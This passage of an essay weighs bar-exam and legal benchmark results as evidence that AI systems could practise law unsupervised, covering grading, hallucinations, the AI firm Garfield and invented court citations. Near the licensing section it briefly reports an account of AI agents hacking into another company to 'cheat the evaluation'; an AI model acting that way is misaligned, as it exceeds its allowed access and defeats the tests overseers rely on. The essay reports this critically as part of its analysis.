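Steady improvement over time can't be the whole explanation, because the common factor still accounted for 77% of the variation after Krakauer removed that trend. But the factor might partly reflect how people design benchmarks. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, and kept 48 of them for most of their analysis. Models' rankings on two reasoning tests often agreed no more closely than their rankings on a reasoning test and a knowledge test, though they should agree more closely if the two kinds of test measure different things.

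Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks in three formats: multiple choice, free answers with a fixed key, and free answers graded by another AI model. Two benchmarks with the same format tended to rank models more similarly than two benchmarks on the same subject did. A model's success on many multiple-choice tests is therefore weaker evidence that it can draft or advise than one might expect from the number of tests.

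A benchmark's label can be misleading. One test of social bias asks, for example, who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may simply reason badly. Models' rankings on this test matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI gives two possible explanations for a common factor in benchmark scores. One deep ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may be improving many separate abilities at the same time because customers want all of them. The scores would look much the same in both cases. Epoch AI finds a little evidence for separate abilities in a second, smaller pattern, in which Anthropic's Claude models do well at computer tasks with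 many steps but relatively badly at images and advanced maths.

If one deep ability underlies both the bar exam and other legal work, anything that raises a model's exam score will tend to improve its other work too, but if there are many abilities, a developer can raise the score without improving anything else. There is no reason to think, for example, that the extra training Shin used to get GPT-4.1 through Japan's multiple-choice exam made the model better at interviewing clients. Chollet (2019) pointed out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers had already gamed human intelligence tests by solving the general form of the problems themselves and programming in the solution.

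Even a perfect correlation between exam scores and performance in practice would show only which model is better, not whether any of them is good enough to work unsupervised. Suppose three models score 50%, 70% and 90% on the bar exam, and handle 10%, 30% and 50% of clients' problems correctly. The correlation is exactly 1, so the exam ranks the models correctly, but the best one still gives clients bad advice half the time.

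### When every leading model scores near the top

The exam is useful for comparing old models with new ones, or small models with large ones, because their scores differ widely. The leading models' scores, however, are converging. In Descrybe's test, ChatGPT 5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by three questions out of 200, a gap that could easily be due to luck. Krakauer calls a benchmark saturated when leading models score above 90%, because it then hardly distinguishes between them.

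Range restriction then affects models as it does lawyers. If every leading model scores between 90% and 100%, their scores will correlate only weakly with how well they do legal work, even if the exam tests something the work requires. A buyer choosing between two of them would learn almost nothing from the exam.

The common factor may also be weaker among newer models. The average correlation between four benchmarks was 0.90 among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 0.43 among four released from September 2024 onwards. The share of variation that the common factor explained fell from 92% to 64%. Krakauer links the change to the arrival of models that specialise in reasoning, but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm it.

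Benchmark developers usually respond to saturation by writing harder questions, and Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index so that it can still compare models after they master one of the tests. Bar examiners have no such reason to make their exam harder, because they want to know whether candidates have reached the minimum standard. Questions that only the best lawyers could answer would not help them judge this.

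When all the serious competitors pass an exam, it can still identify weak systems. Customers have good reason to avoid a company whose legal advice comes from a small, cheap model that gets 55% of the MBE questions right. But a pass no longer distinguishes the systems that could practise safely from those that couldn't.

### A dilemma for critics

Some people have treated AI's success as an argument against the exam itself. Above the Law's *New GPT-4 Passes All Sections of the Uniform Bar Exam* (2023) expressed hope that the result might end the exam. The Canadian law firm Lerners reports in *Kim Kardashian Failed the Bar Exam. That's Not the Story* (2025) that Max Raskin argued in the Washington Post that year for abolishing the exam, partly on the grounds that AI already drafts contracts about as well as a junior lawyer at a firm. Lerners disagrees with him.

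Critics who say that the bar exam measures little in people, because it has little to do with legal work, should give a model's fail as little weight as a pass. For example, they can't dismiss GPT-4's 297 on these grounds and then cite the low marks in Japan as proof that AI is incompetent.

People who would treat a model's pass exactly like a person's face a similar problem, because they need the exam to be good evidence about people. Research on lawyers has found only a modest link between exam scores and later performance, so on their view a model's pass would also be only modest evidence.

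Critics can partly rely on Kane's view that legal knowledge is necessary but not sufficient, which makes a fail more informative than a pass. But the fail is more informative only if it came from a lack of knowledge, which is harder to assume for a model than for a person. GPT-4.1 still failed the Japanese exam after training on true-or-false questions, whereas a person who could judge each statement correctly would have little trouble writing the answers as a string of digits. Testers who want to know why a model failed should therefore change the format and retest it.

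Nobody can work out from a total score which abilities lie behind it, but experiments can show this much more easily for models than for people. As Sühr and colleagues point out, researchers can change the order of the answers or the wording of a question and compare the same model's responses, without the earlier attempt affecting the later one. They could also supply the relevant law to see how much of a score depends on recall, or remove a vital fact from the tenant's file to see whether the model responds with a question about it.

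Critics can also rely on the mistakes themselves instead of the score, as the Polish jury did when it disqualified the models. A judgment that misapplies the law harms the losing party in the same way whether a person or a model wrote it, and we can see that without a theory of what exams measure. Likewise, a sound memo on the tenant's deposit is useful to her whoever wrote it, though one sound memo doesn't show that the next will be as good.

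## How AI systems perform on legal work itself

Researchers can measure how often a system's legal work is sound by giving it many legal tasks and checking each result. For the tasks they test, they don't have to infer its performance from an exam. The largest such tests appeared in 2026, and their results depend heavily on whether nearly complete work counts as a success.

### Legal research

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can answer the kind of question a lawyer researches before advising a client. The researchers work for Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. Fifteen practising lawyers wrote and reviewed 413 questions on US law, spending about four hours on each. In one of them, the client is a Virginia haulage company that leases two refrigerated trailers from a finance company. The trailers break down, the manufacturer goes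 bankrupt, and the client stops paying. The agent has to work out whether the client may do that and whether the finance company is responsible for the trailers.

For each question, the lawyers wrote a rubric listing what a correct answer must contain, such as a particular statute or the right conclusion. Rubrics average about nine requirements. An answer passes only if it meets all of them and its cited sources check out. The all-pass rate is the share of answers that pass. Drozdov and colleagues also report partial credit, which gives more points for important requirements.

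The agents could search the web and a database of court decisions for up to three hours per question. Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the thirteen models, earning 85.4% of the available points, with an all-pass rate of 42.9%.

When the same model had to answer from memory in a single response, the test's closest match to a closed-book bar exam, it fully passed only 8.7% of the questions. Part of the drop may come from the source check, since a model can hardly remember working web addresses. But the model's partial credit also fell, to 63.0%.

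The agents had more trouble when legal authorities conflicted or had to be combined. Across all thirteen models, they passed 20.4% of those questions and 29.9% of the others. They did much better in health law (44.2%) than in family law (14.9%).

Newer models have improved on these results. On Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* leaderboard of 5 November 2026, which uses 208 of the questions, Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first with 55.8%, and three other models score 55.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 43.8% on this smaller set, about the same as before, so the 12-point gain comes from better models rather than easier questions.

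### Work on a client's file

Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, built the Legal Agent Benchmark to test AI agents on longer assignments. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) explain in *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* that each task gives the agent a short request, worded as a partner would put it to a junior lawyer, and a folder of documents, some of them irrelevant. The agent has to produce a finished piece of work.

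In one task, a fictional software company is being sold for $458 million, and some of its contracts contain terms that take effect when it changes hands. The agent has to find those terms, assess the risk to the deal and write a memo for the board. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues. One criterion is whether the memo points out that one licence would stop being exclusive after the sale.

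Harvey published its first scores in May 2026 in Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra's *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (2026), and the best model fully passed 7.1% of tasks. In July the evaluation company Artificial Analysis ran its own version of the benchmark, and the best score was 14.2%. The company's *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports that 13 of the 28 models did not fully pass any task.

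Two newer versions each use 120 private tasks from Harvey. Gemini 4 Argon leads Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, updated on 19 November 2026, fully passing 27.1% of tasks and meeting 96.3% of the individual criteria. In early December, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 led Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, passing 20.8% of tasks and meeting 94.4% of criteria. Mercor reports a best score of 27.4% on the 1,749 public tasks in its *Harvey LAB*, but developers are free to train their models on those tasks.

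Scores from different versions aren't comparable, so the rise from 7.1% to 27.1% is only a rough guide to progress. Artificial Analysis tested two OpenAI models under the same rules, which gives a better guide. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 8.6%, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 15.0%.

The two current versions rank models quite differently:

| Model | Vals AI, tasks fully passed | Artificial Analysis, tasks fully passed | Material hallucinations per task |
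|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Artificial Analysis gives a task no credit if the work contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead the reader on a point of substance, even if the work meets every criterion. This rule probably explains much of the difference. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks twelfth on the other leaderboard but second on Artificial Analysis's, with nearly the same score, because models that hallucinate more often fall behind it.

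The two companies also run the models with different software, which can greatly affect scores. In a Stanford student project, *CS224R Final Writeup*, changing only the software around a model raised the share of criteria it met from 40% to 69%. A score therefore measures the whole system, including its tools and instructions. A firm that buys the same model in another product may get different results.

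### How 96% becomes 27%

It may seem odd that a model can meet 96.3% of the criteria and still fail nearly three-quarters of the tasks. The public version of the benchmark had about 75,000 criteria for 1,250 tasks when it came out, or 60 per task. Suppose that the private tasks are similar, and that a model has a 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion, whatever happens on the others. Its chance of meeting all 60 is then:

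0.963⁶⁰ ≈ 0.10

If its errors were independent, Gemini 4 Argon would meet every criterion in about 10% of tasks. It does so in 27.1%, which suggests that its errors are concentrated in some of the tasks. It misses about 2.2 criteria per task on average (3.7% of 60), so it must miss an average of about three in the tasks where it misses any.

Errors could cluster in some tasks for several reasons. Rubrics differ in length, and short ones are easier to satisfy completely. If half the tasks had 20 criteria and the other half had 100, a model with independent errors would pass 47% of the short ones and 2% of the long ones, or about 25% overall. The difference in length alone would nearly explain the observed figure. One mistake can also cause others. In the software company task, each legal issue has between four and nine criteria, so an agent that misreads one contract may get the facts, the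 level of risk and the recommended action wrong together.

Bunching would be useful to a law firm if the firm could tell in advance which tasks were safe to delegate. The benchmark doesn't yet provide much evidence about which tasks those are, because it has only five private tasks for each of 24 areas of practice.

The same arithmetic makes all-pass rates from different benchmarks hard to compare. A model with a 96.3% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would pass 71% of tasks with nine criteria each, the average in Legal Research Bench. To pass 90% of tasks with 60 criteria each, it would need a 99.8% chance of meeting each criterion.

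### Holding the benchmarks to the exam's standards

Benchmark scores need the same kind of support as bar exam scores before anyone can rely on them. The most serious gap is that nobody seems to have published an all-pass rate for lawyers on either Legal Research Bench or the Legal Agent Benchmark. The best models' 27% on Harvey's tasks would be a poor result if new lawyers would fully pass 80% of them, but would already put the models ahead if new lawyers would pass only 15%.

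The grading is also open to doubt, because AI models do it. Drozdov and colleagues checked their AI grader, GPT-5.4, against three lawyers on 45 answers. It agreed with the majority of the lawyers on 87.4% of the individual requirements. On whether a whole answer passed, it agreed with them 86.7% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the lawyers themselves. This is much more reassuring than GPT-4o's grading of the Polish judgments. It probably helps that the rubrics break each answer into small, specific requirements. But 45 answers is a small sample. Also, if lawyers disagree about one answer in eight, even an excellent lawyer wouldn't score 100%.

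Vals AI scores the Legal Agent Benchmark by averaging the results of two AI graders, and Artificial Analysis averages three. Artificial Analysis compared the single grader in its July version with a panel of other leading models, but that comparison would not reveal mistakes that all of them make. Small grading errors matter because the rubrics are long. A grader that wrongly failed 1% of satisfied criteria would reject about 45% of flawless work on tasks with 60 criteria.

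The rubrics have had faults too. According to Vals AI, Harvey removed 17 criteria from the private tasks because no answer could meet them. Each one had made its task impossible to pass, so earlier scores were too low on as many as 17 of the 120 tasks.

With only 120 tasks, chance also affects the scores. An all-pass rate of 27% has a standard error of about four points, so Gemini 4 Argon's true rate could be between about 19% and 35%. Its lead over the next few models is weak evidence that it is better than they are.

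The tests also leave out some of the same things as the bar exam. Harvey's folders contain the documents needed for the task, and there is no client who might forget to mention a fact or change their mind. Legal Research Bench includes only questions with an objective answer, which rules out strategy, negotiation and counselling. Predicting performance in legal practice from these scores requires less extrapolation than predicting it from an exam score, but still requires some.

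### Whether work has to be perfect

Grupen and colleagues defend all-pass grading with the example of a report that finds eight of ten risks in a deal. They write that such a report "is not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete", because a missed risk could change the price or come to light after the sale.

Mercor's *Best AI models for Big Law associates* gives partial credit on 100 drafting and analysis tasks. One task is to draft a contract for shipping a student-built prototype to Dubai. Mercor argues that a draft that covers export controls and liability but omits insurance is more useful than one that covers none of the three. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest average score, 78.7%.

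Partial credit is appropriate for testing whether a model can do entry-level work that a lawyer then checks, since the lawyer can add the missing insurance clause, but a stricter standard is appropriate for unsupervised practice.

Even for unsupervised practice, all-pass grading is probably too strict. Harvey's criteria include formatting choices as well as legal conclusions, and a badly formatted memo seldom harms anyone. Partners expect to correct what junior lawyers give them. The bar exam doesn't demand perfection either, since a candidate can write two poor memos and still pass.

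A standard closer to minimum competence would be whether the work contains a mistake that could hurt the client. Legal Research Bench roughly allows for this, because the lawyers gave the most weight to requirements such as the central legal conclusion. On average, the thirteen models missed at least one of these top-weighted requirements in 29.5% of their answers. If only these requirements counted, the models would have passed about 70% of the questions instead of 27%. Even so, few clients would accept a lawyer who got something this important wrong in three answers out of ten.

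For some legal work, experts may not agree on any list of requirements. Guha (2026) objects in *LegalBench2* that most tests treat answers as right or wrong, whereas lawyers often see them as better or worse and disagree about which is which. In Guha's new benchmark, several lawyers compare pairs of responses, which should capture judgement better than a checklist does. However, lawyers can prefer one memo to another even when neither is good enough to send to a client.

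### False statements and faulty reasons

A rubric that lists what a memo should contain may not catch false material in it. Among the 15 top entries on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, Muse Spark 1.3 met the largest share of criteria, 96.0%, but also had the most material hallucinations, 1.68 per task. Astra for Law 6.2 had 0.03 per task.

Astra's rate is far lower than those in earlier tests of legal software. Drozdov and colleagues cite research by Varun Magesh and others, first released in 2024, in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. The two measures differ because Artificial Analysis checks statements against documents given to the agent, whereas Magesh's team asked open questions about the law.

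Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LexAgentHallu*, tested 18 agents on 3,414 problems in Chinese law, some from China's national judicial exam, and examined the agents' reasoning as well as their final answers. Even the best agent made at least one error in 89.0% of its attempts.

That figure exaggerates how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. Zhou and colleagues kept only closed-ended questions that six other models had failed on every attempt. They also counted 27 kinds of error as hallucinations, including wrong deadlines and skipped steps. An AI model did the grading, and newer models have since overtaken the ones the agents ran on.

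On average, 68% of the agents' correct answers still contained an error of legal substance in the reasoning. Such an answer earns full marks on a multiple-choice bar exam, but it could leave a client worse off, because a lawyer who reaches the right conclusion for the wrong reason may give bad advice when one fact changes.

### Comparisons with lawyers

Other studies compare AI with lawyers, but use more lenient standards. In October 2025 Vals AI published a test of 210 legal research questions. Law firms and academics graded the answers blind. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), the lawyers' answers were 71% accurate, and those of four AI products were 79% to 81% accurate. The lawyers took about 23 minutes per answer, and the AI products took seconds or minutes.

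The AI products did better than the lawyers on 15 of the 21 types of question. The lawyers still did better when they had to tell similar precedents apart or reconcile conflicting ones. Agents did worst on the same kind of problem in Legal Research Bench a year later. The products in the study may not be typical, because the results leave out the three largest providers of AI legal research. One of them, vLex, had agreed to take part but withdrew before publication.

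A contract-drafting study by the research group LegalBenchmarks.ai comes closest to giving a pass rate for lawyers. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time. The best lawyer did so 70% of the time and the best AI tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 73.3%, a difference of one contract across 30 tasks. The 56.7% figure is probably more important, because it is a reason not to assume that human lawyers would do nearly perfect work on Harvey's tasks.

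When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can issue a default judgment, which is a ruling for the creditor without a hearing. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 such judgments from a Los Angeles court. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a claim filed too late. In 10% of cases, the court should have reduced the amount. The court's lawyers have only about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements, so these errors don't necessarily mean they were careless.

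An AI system could therefore make a fair number of mistakes and still do as well as lawyers working under such pressure. But the comparison has to involve the same cases, because a 4% rate of serious defects in routine debt claims does not show how often lawyers would miss a risk in a $458 million sale.

### Lawyers who use AI

Worledge and colleagues then tested an assistant that checks each legal requirement in a case and shows the passages it relies on. In an experiment with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The students had more time per case than court staff do, so the benefit might be larger in a busy court. However, staff in a hurry might also accept the assistant's mistakes more readily.

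In earlier experiments, AI improved speed more reliably than quality. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, randomly gave some law students access to GPT-4. Those with access worked much faster, but the quality of their legal analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

Daniel Schwarcz and others followed this up in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, which tested two newer tools with students on six legal tasks. Vincent AI looks up legal sources before it writes, and OpenAI's o1-preview works through a problem at length before answering. Both improved the quality of the students' work. Productivity rose significantly on five of the six tasks, by 38% to 115% with Vincent and by 34% to 140% with o1-preview. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of such experiments, notes that o1-preview improved quality more, especially depth of analysis, while Vincent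 mainly saved time. According to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), students using Vincent produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI, whereas o1-preview introduced new ones.

*How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, an article in Insurance Thought Leadership by one of the researchers, argues that studies should test whether lawyers who use AI outperform comparable lawyers who don't, rather than how well AI works alone. That is the right comparison for a firm deciding whether to buy a tool, and the experiments give fairly good evidence that those who use AI often do better, at least among law students.

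In all these experiments, a person decided what to hand in, so the results don't show how well the AI would perform unsupervised. The students may have improved on the AI's work by catching some of its mistakes, or made it worse by spoiling some good answers.

### Do short questions predict longer work?

Nobody seems to have given the same set of models both a complete bar exam and one of these longer tests. The closest substitute for the bar exam is LegalBench, a large collection of legal problems. Some involve deciding whether a set of facts raises a certain legal issue, and others involve stating a rule or interpreting a clause. Like the multiple-choice part of the bar exam, LegalBench consists mostly of short questions with a correct answer.

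On Vals AI's *LegalBench* leaderboard of 1 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 leads with 88.6% and the other top models are close behind. Vals AI calls the test "largely saturated". Models with almost the same score can differ enormously at research:

| Model | LegalBench | Legal Research Bench, all-pass |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 20.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.0% | 55.3% |
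| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.9% | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.6% | 43.8% |
| Laguna XS.2 | 71.0% | 1.0% |

Rankings on the two tests still correlate at about 0.57 across the 56 models on both leaderboards. That is higher than any correlation between bar exam scores and lawyers' ratings in Nevada. It is also not much lower than the correlation of about 0.66 between the two tests of longer work, Legal Research Bench and Vals AI's version of the Legal Agent Benchmark, which have 35 models in common. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, fully passes 50.5% of the research questions but only 9.2% of Harvey's tasks. If results on two tests of legal work differ this much, we can't expect results on a test of short questions to match both closely.

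However, much of the 0.57 correlation probably comes from newer models beating older ones at everything. Twelve of the thirteen models that Drozdov and colleagues tested are also on the LegalBench leaderboard, and all twelve came out between February and June 2026. Among these twelve, the correlation is about −0.27, so models with higher LegalBench scores tended to do slightly worse at research. With so few models, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.4, but a strong positive link looks unlikely.

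Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked fourth of thirteen models when they answered research questions from memory but tenth when they had search tools, possibly because it used its tools less than any other model. It cited an average of four sources, while the lawyers' own answers relied on about six. A closed-book exam rewards what a model remembers and can't show how thoroughly it will look things up. Searching more isn't enough either, since Kimi K2.6 used its tools 112 times per question and passed only 15.5%.

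Low scores on LegalBench are more informative than high ones about how models perform on the research questions. Nine of the 56 models score below 80% on LegalBench, and none of those nine fully passes more than 30.3% of the research questions. The thirteen models that score above 86% fully pass between 18.3% and 55.3%. This fits Kane's view that legal knowledge is necessary but not sufficient.

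## What unsupervised practice requires, and what evidence would support it

When a court licenses a law graduate, it accepts that nobody will check most of the graduate's work before clients act on it. The court bases this decision only partly on the exam score. It also relies on the graduate's education and character, and on safeguards that apply once the graduate starts work.

### What else a licence rests on

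A law degree normally takes three years, during which many teachers read the student's work and some weak students drop out. The nearest equivalent for a model is a record of tests on legal tasks. Such a record can cover far more work than any student produces. However, developers often choose which results to publish, while a student can't leave bad grades off a transcript.

Before admission, examiners also look into a candidate's character, including any criminal convictions and dishonesty. Testers can examine a model's honesty more thoroughly by putting it in a thousand invented situations where lying to a client would hide a mistake, and counting how often it lies. But the model may behave differently with a real client. A model's record may also include worrying incidents. Kalish reports that Nippon Life's lawyers have pointed the court to OpenAI's account of a swarm of AI agents that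 hacked into another company to "cheat the evaluation". A law graduate who had done this would have trouble getting a licence, though the incident doesn't show that a legal product would do anything similar.

Lawyers have a duty to decline work they can't do competently, unless they can learn what they need in time or bring in someone who knows it. A new lawyer may legally handle a billion-dollar merger on the first day, and this duty is the main reason such a broad licence is tolerable.

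A model licensed to practise as broadly as a lawyer would need to recognise its limits at least as well as a lawyer does. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, cite 2025 research in which extra reasoning training made models 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer when they lacked the necessary information. Newer models may do better, but the bar exam wouldn't show this because it doesn't penalise guessing.

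Lawyers must also refuse clients whose interests conflict with those of another client. A popular chatbot could easily advise a landlord and the landlord's tenant on the same afternoon, with no way of connecting the two conversations.

If a lawyer does bad work, the client can sue and the court can take away the lawyer's licence. Neither remedy works on a model, which has no money or career to lose. They can work on the company that runs it, so equivalent safeguards have to come from rules about who is responsible for the model's mistakes.

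### Copied mistakes and new versions

Suppose 10,000 clients each have their own lawyer, and each lawyer has a 1% chance of getting a certain filing deadline wrong. About 100 clients will miss the deadline. Now suppose all 10,000 use one AI system, which has a 1% chance of having learned the deadline wrong. The average is still 100, but either nobody misses the deadline or all 10,000 do. An insurer that can easily pay 100 claims a year might go bankrupt if it received 10,000 at once.

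Copied mistakes are also easier to find and correct. When one lawyer misses a deadline, other lawyers who have the same deadline wrong may never hear about it. A company that finds this mistake in its software can fix it for everybody and look up which clients it affected.

The second difference is that a company can replace a model overnight. A lawyer's abilities change too, but a court can assume the person it admitted in November is much the same in December. A new version of a model can be better on average and still fail at something its predecessor did well. According to Lou and Shin, researchers found that a change of model or instructions was twice as likely to make the results worse when requests left something out, sometimes lowering accuracy by up to 20 percentage points.

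A licence for an AI system would have to apply to a particular version, including its instructions and tools, and lapse when the company makes a substantial change. The company couldn't rely on the tested version forever, because the law also changes.

### Garfield AI

Garfield AI, a firm in England, is the closest thing so far to a licensed AI lawyer. It helps people and businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates law firms in England and Wales, authorised it in 2025. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) dates the approval to June, but the law firm Dechert dates the SRA's announcement to 6 May.

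In the service described by Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, a client uploads an unpaid invoice and any contract. The system checks whether the client has waited too long to sue and looks up company records to see whether the debtor can pay. It then offers to draft a polite reminder for £2 or a formal demand for £7.50. If the debtor disputes the bill, the system prompts the client for the relevant facts and drafts a reply. It can then start a claim and prepare the papers for trial.

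In June 2026, Garfield announced its first win at trial. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant, had sued a hospitality business for about £7,000 in unpaid fees. The three-hour hearing took place on 14 May, according to Solicitors Journal's *AI lawyer achieves historic court win*. The judge later awarded Taquidir the full sum and rejected the business's counterclaim. Bar & Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial* reports that Taquidir had paid about £400 in AI fees.

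Press accounts differ on how much people did. Australasian Lawyer's *AI law firm wins at trial in a claimed world first* (2026) wrote that Garfield prepares claims "without any human lawyer involvement". Robbie (2026), in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, wrote that no lawyer oversaw the work before trial. Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* gives the most detailed account of who did what:

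| Part of the case | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Supplying the facts and deciding to go on at each stage | Taquidir |
| Demand letter, statement of the claim and reply to the counterclaim | AI system |
| Four witness statements and the file of documents for trial | AI system |
| Finding barristers willing to take the case | Philip Young, Garfield's founder and an experienced litigator |
| Choosing a barrister from Young's list | Taquidir |
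| Arguing the case and questioning witnesses | Dominic Li, a junior barrister |

The firm still has lawyers, according to the SRA's news release. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance. The system takes no step without the client's approval, and it can't suggest past court decisions, because the SRA considers them a high-risk area for language models. The SRA also mentions supervision and monitoring processes, with closer oversight of claims in the first months.

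None of this requires a solicitor to read every document before it goes out. Young told Legal Futures in 2025 that he was looking at all the documents in live claims but planned to switch to checking a sample chosen by risk. Legal Futures does not mention whether a solicitor read Taquidir's papers. If Young has made the switch, some of Garfield's documents now take effect with only a client's approval. That would be unsupervised practice as defined here, though in a very narrow field and with solicitors who answer for the results.

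Garfield describes its product as an AI lawyer. When the Law Society Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, gave the system its usual interview questions, the system replied that it was not a lawyer and that anyone who wanted legal advice "should instruct a solicitor".

The win is encouraging, but it isn't strong evidence of competence. The central issue was an oral agreement, so the outcome probably depended a good deal on how the witnesses answered Li's questions. People with good claims can also win with mediocre papers. Li did tell Legal Futures that Garfield's preparation helped present the case clearly, and the other side's lawyers had a strong incentive to point out any mistakes in it.

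Garfield says that users have started more than 600 claims and that it has recovered or resolved over £500,000, about £830 per claim. The money is useful to people who might otherwise have written off the debt, but the figures don't show how many claims contained a serious mistake, how many good claims failed, or how solicitors would have done with the same invoices.

### Invented citations

There is much more information about what happens when people file AI's work without checking it. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI made up, usually references to cases that don't exist. The database grew from about 712 cases at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 2,334 in late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations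 in legal filings*, 2026).

The number of new cases is now falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter when it was just over half finished. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and doesn't think the overall number is very high. The latest figures may still rise as he finds more decisions.

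*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. In October, Vaquill AI (2026), which sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers. Courts had imposed a professional sanction in 116 of them. Britain has far fewer known cases. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had counted 100 confirmed or suspected ones by late October.

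These totals don't measure how often AI makes things up. The database leaves out inventions that no court noticed, and nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. There are probably many such filings, since Kalish cites two studies that detected AI-style writing in over 18% of filings by people representing themselves. A few thousand known cases could therefore reflect a low error rate. If the totals fall, the reason could be that more people are checking their citations, which wouldn't show whether the models are safe to use without checks.

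A rule that a lawyer must review AI's work protects clients only if the lawyer does so. The lawyers in the database were supposed to review it, but some signed it without doing so, in effect letting AI practise unsupervised.

An invented case is also one of the easiest mistakes to catch, because anyone can look it up. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court that observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations. Hicks describes research by Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. A database can't flag a missing argument, and Hicks writes that catching one takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

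### Who is allowed to give legal advice

Nippon Life's lawsuit against OpenAI is about whether ChatGPT is allowed to do legal work, as well as how well it does it. Laws against unauthorised practice forbid unlicensed people from doing legal work for others, however good they are at it. Anyone may represent themselves, so Graciela Dela Torre broke no such law by writing her own filings. Kalish points out that a friend who gave her the same help as ChatGPT would clearly have broken the law.

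Illinois has two laws that might apply. The older one, from the 1800s, bars unlicensed persons from practising law. The other, from 1917, bans corporations from providing legal services to customers. Kalish thinks the 1917 law fits OpenAI better, but Nippon sued under the older one, which may make its case harder to win.

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT can't intend anything. Nippon replies that it is suing OpenAI, which trained the model and is responsible for its product.

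In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court said that the older law protected people from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Evidence that a system makes few mistakes would be relevant to that purpose, but it wouldn't be a defence for an unlicensed company, just as being good at legal work isn't a defence for an unlicensed person. Even a ruling in OpenAI's favour wouldn't show that ChatGPT gives good advice.

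### The evidence a regulator could ask for

A regulator that wanted to license an unsupervised system would first have to decide what the licence covers, because "practising law" is too broad to test. A testable claim might be that this version of the system helps tenants in Ohio recover deposits of up to $5,000 and makes a serious error in fewer than 1% of matters. The regulator would also have to define a serious error before the test starts, for example as one that could cause the client to lose money or a legal right. Otherwise the developer could dispute afterwards whether each mistake counts.

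The test should use real tenants' matters, described in the tenants' own words. Lou and Shin object that legal benchmarks give models facts that a lawyer has already selected and ordered. They describe an experiment in which retired judges compared claims that lawyers and non-lawyers had written from the same facts, without knowing who wrote which. The judges rated the non-lawyers' claims lower, and those claims sometimes included relevant details without making clear why they mattered. When Lou and Shin themselves rewrote questions from a legal benchmark to resemble the non-lawyers' writing, three models did worse.

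Testers also have to choose the matters at random. If the developer picks them or drops the confusing ones, the test will be easier than the work the system will do. In a confusing matter, for example, a tenant might write three angry pages about the landlord and leave out the fact that decides the case.

Lawyers should handle some of the same matters, and reviewers should assess the work without knowing who did it. Without this comparison, nobody can tell whether a 2% rate of serious error is bad. A court had approved all the default judgments in the Los Angeles audit, yet 4% of them should never have existed. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 1,100 matters handled by the system and another 1,100 by lawyers to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 4% one.

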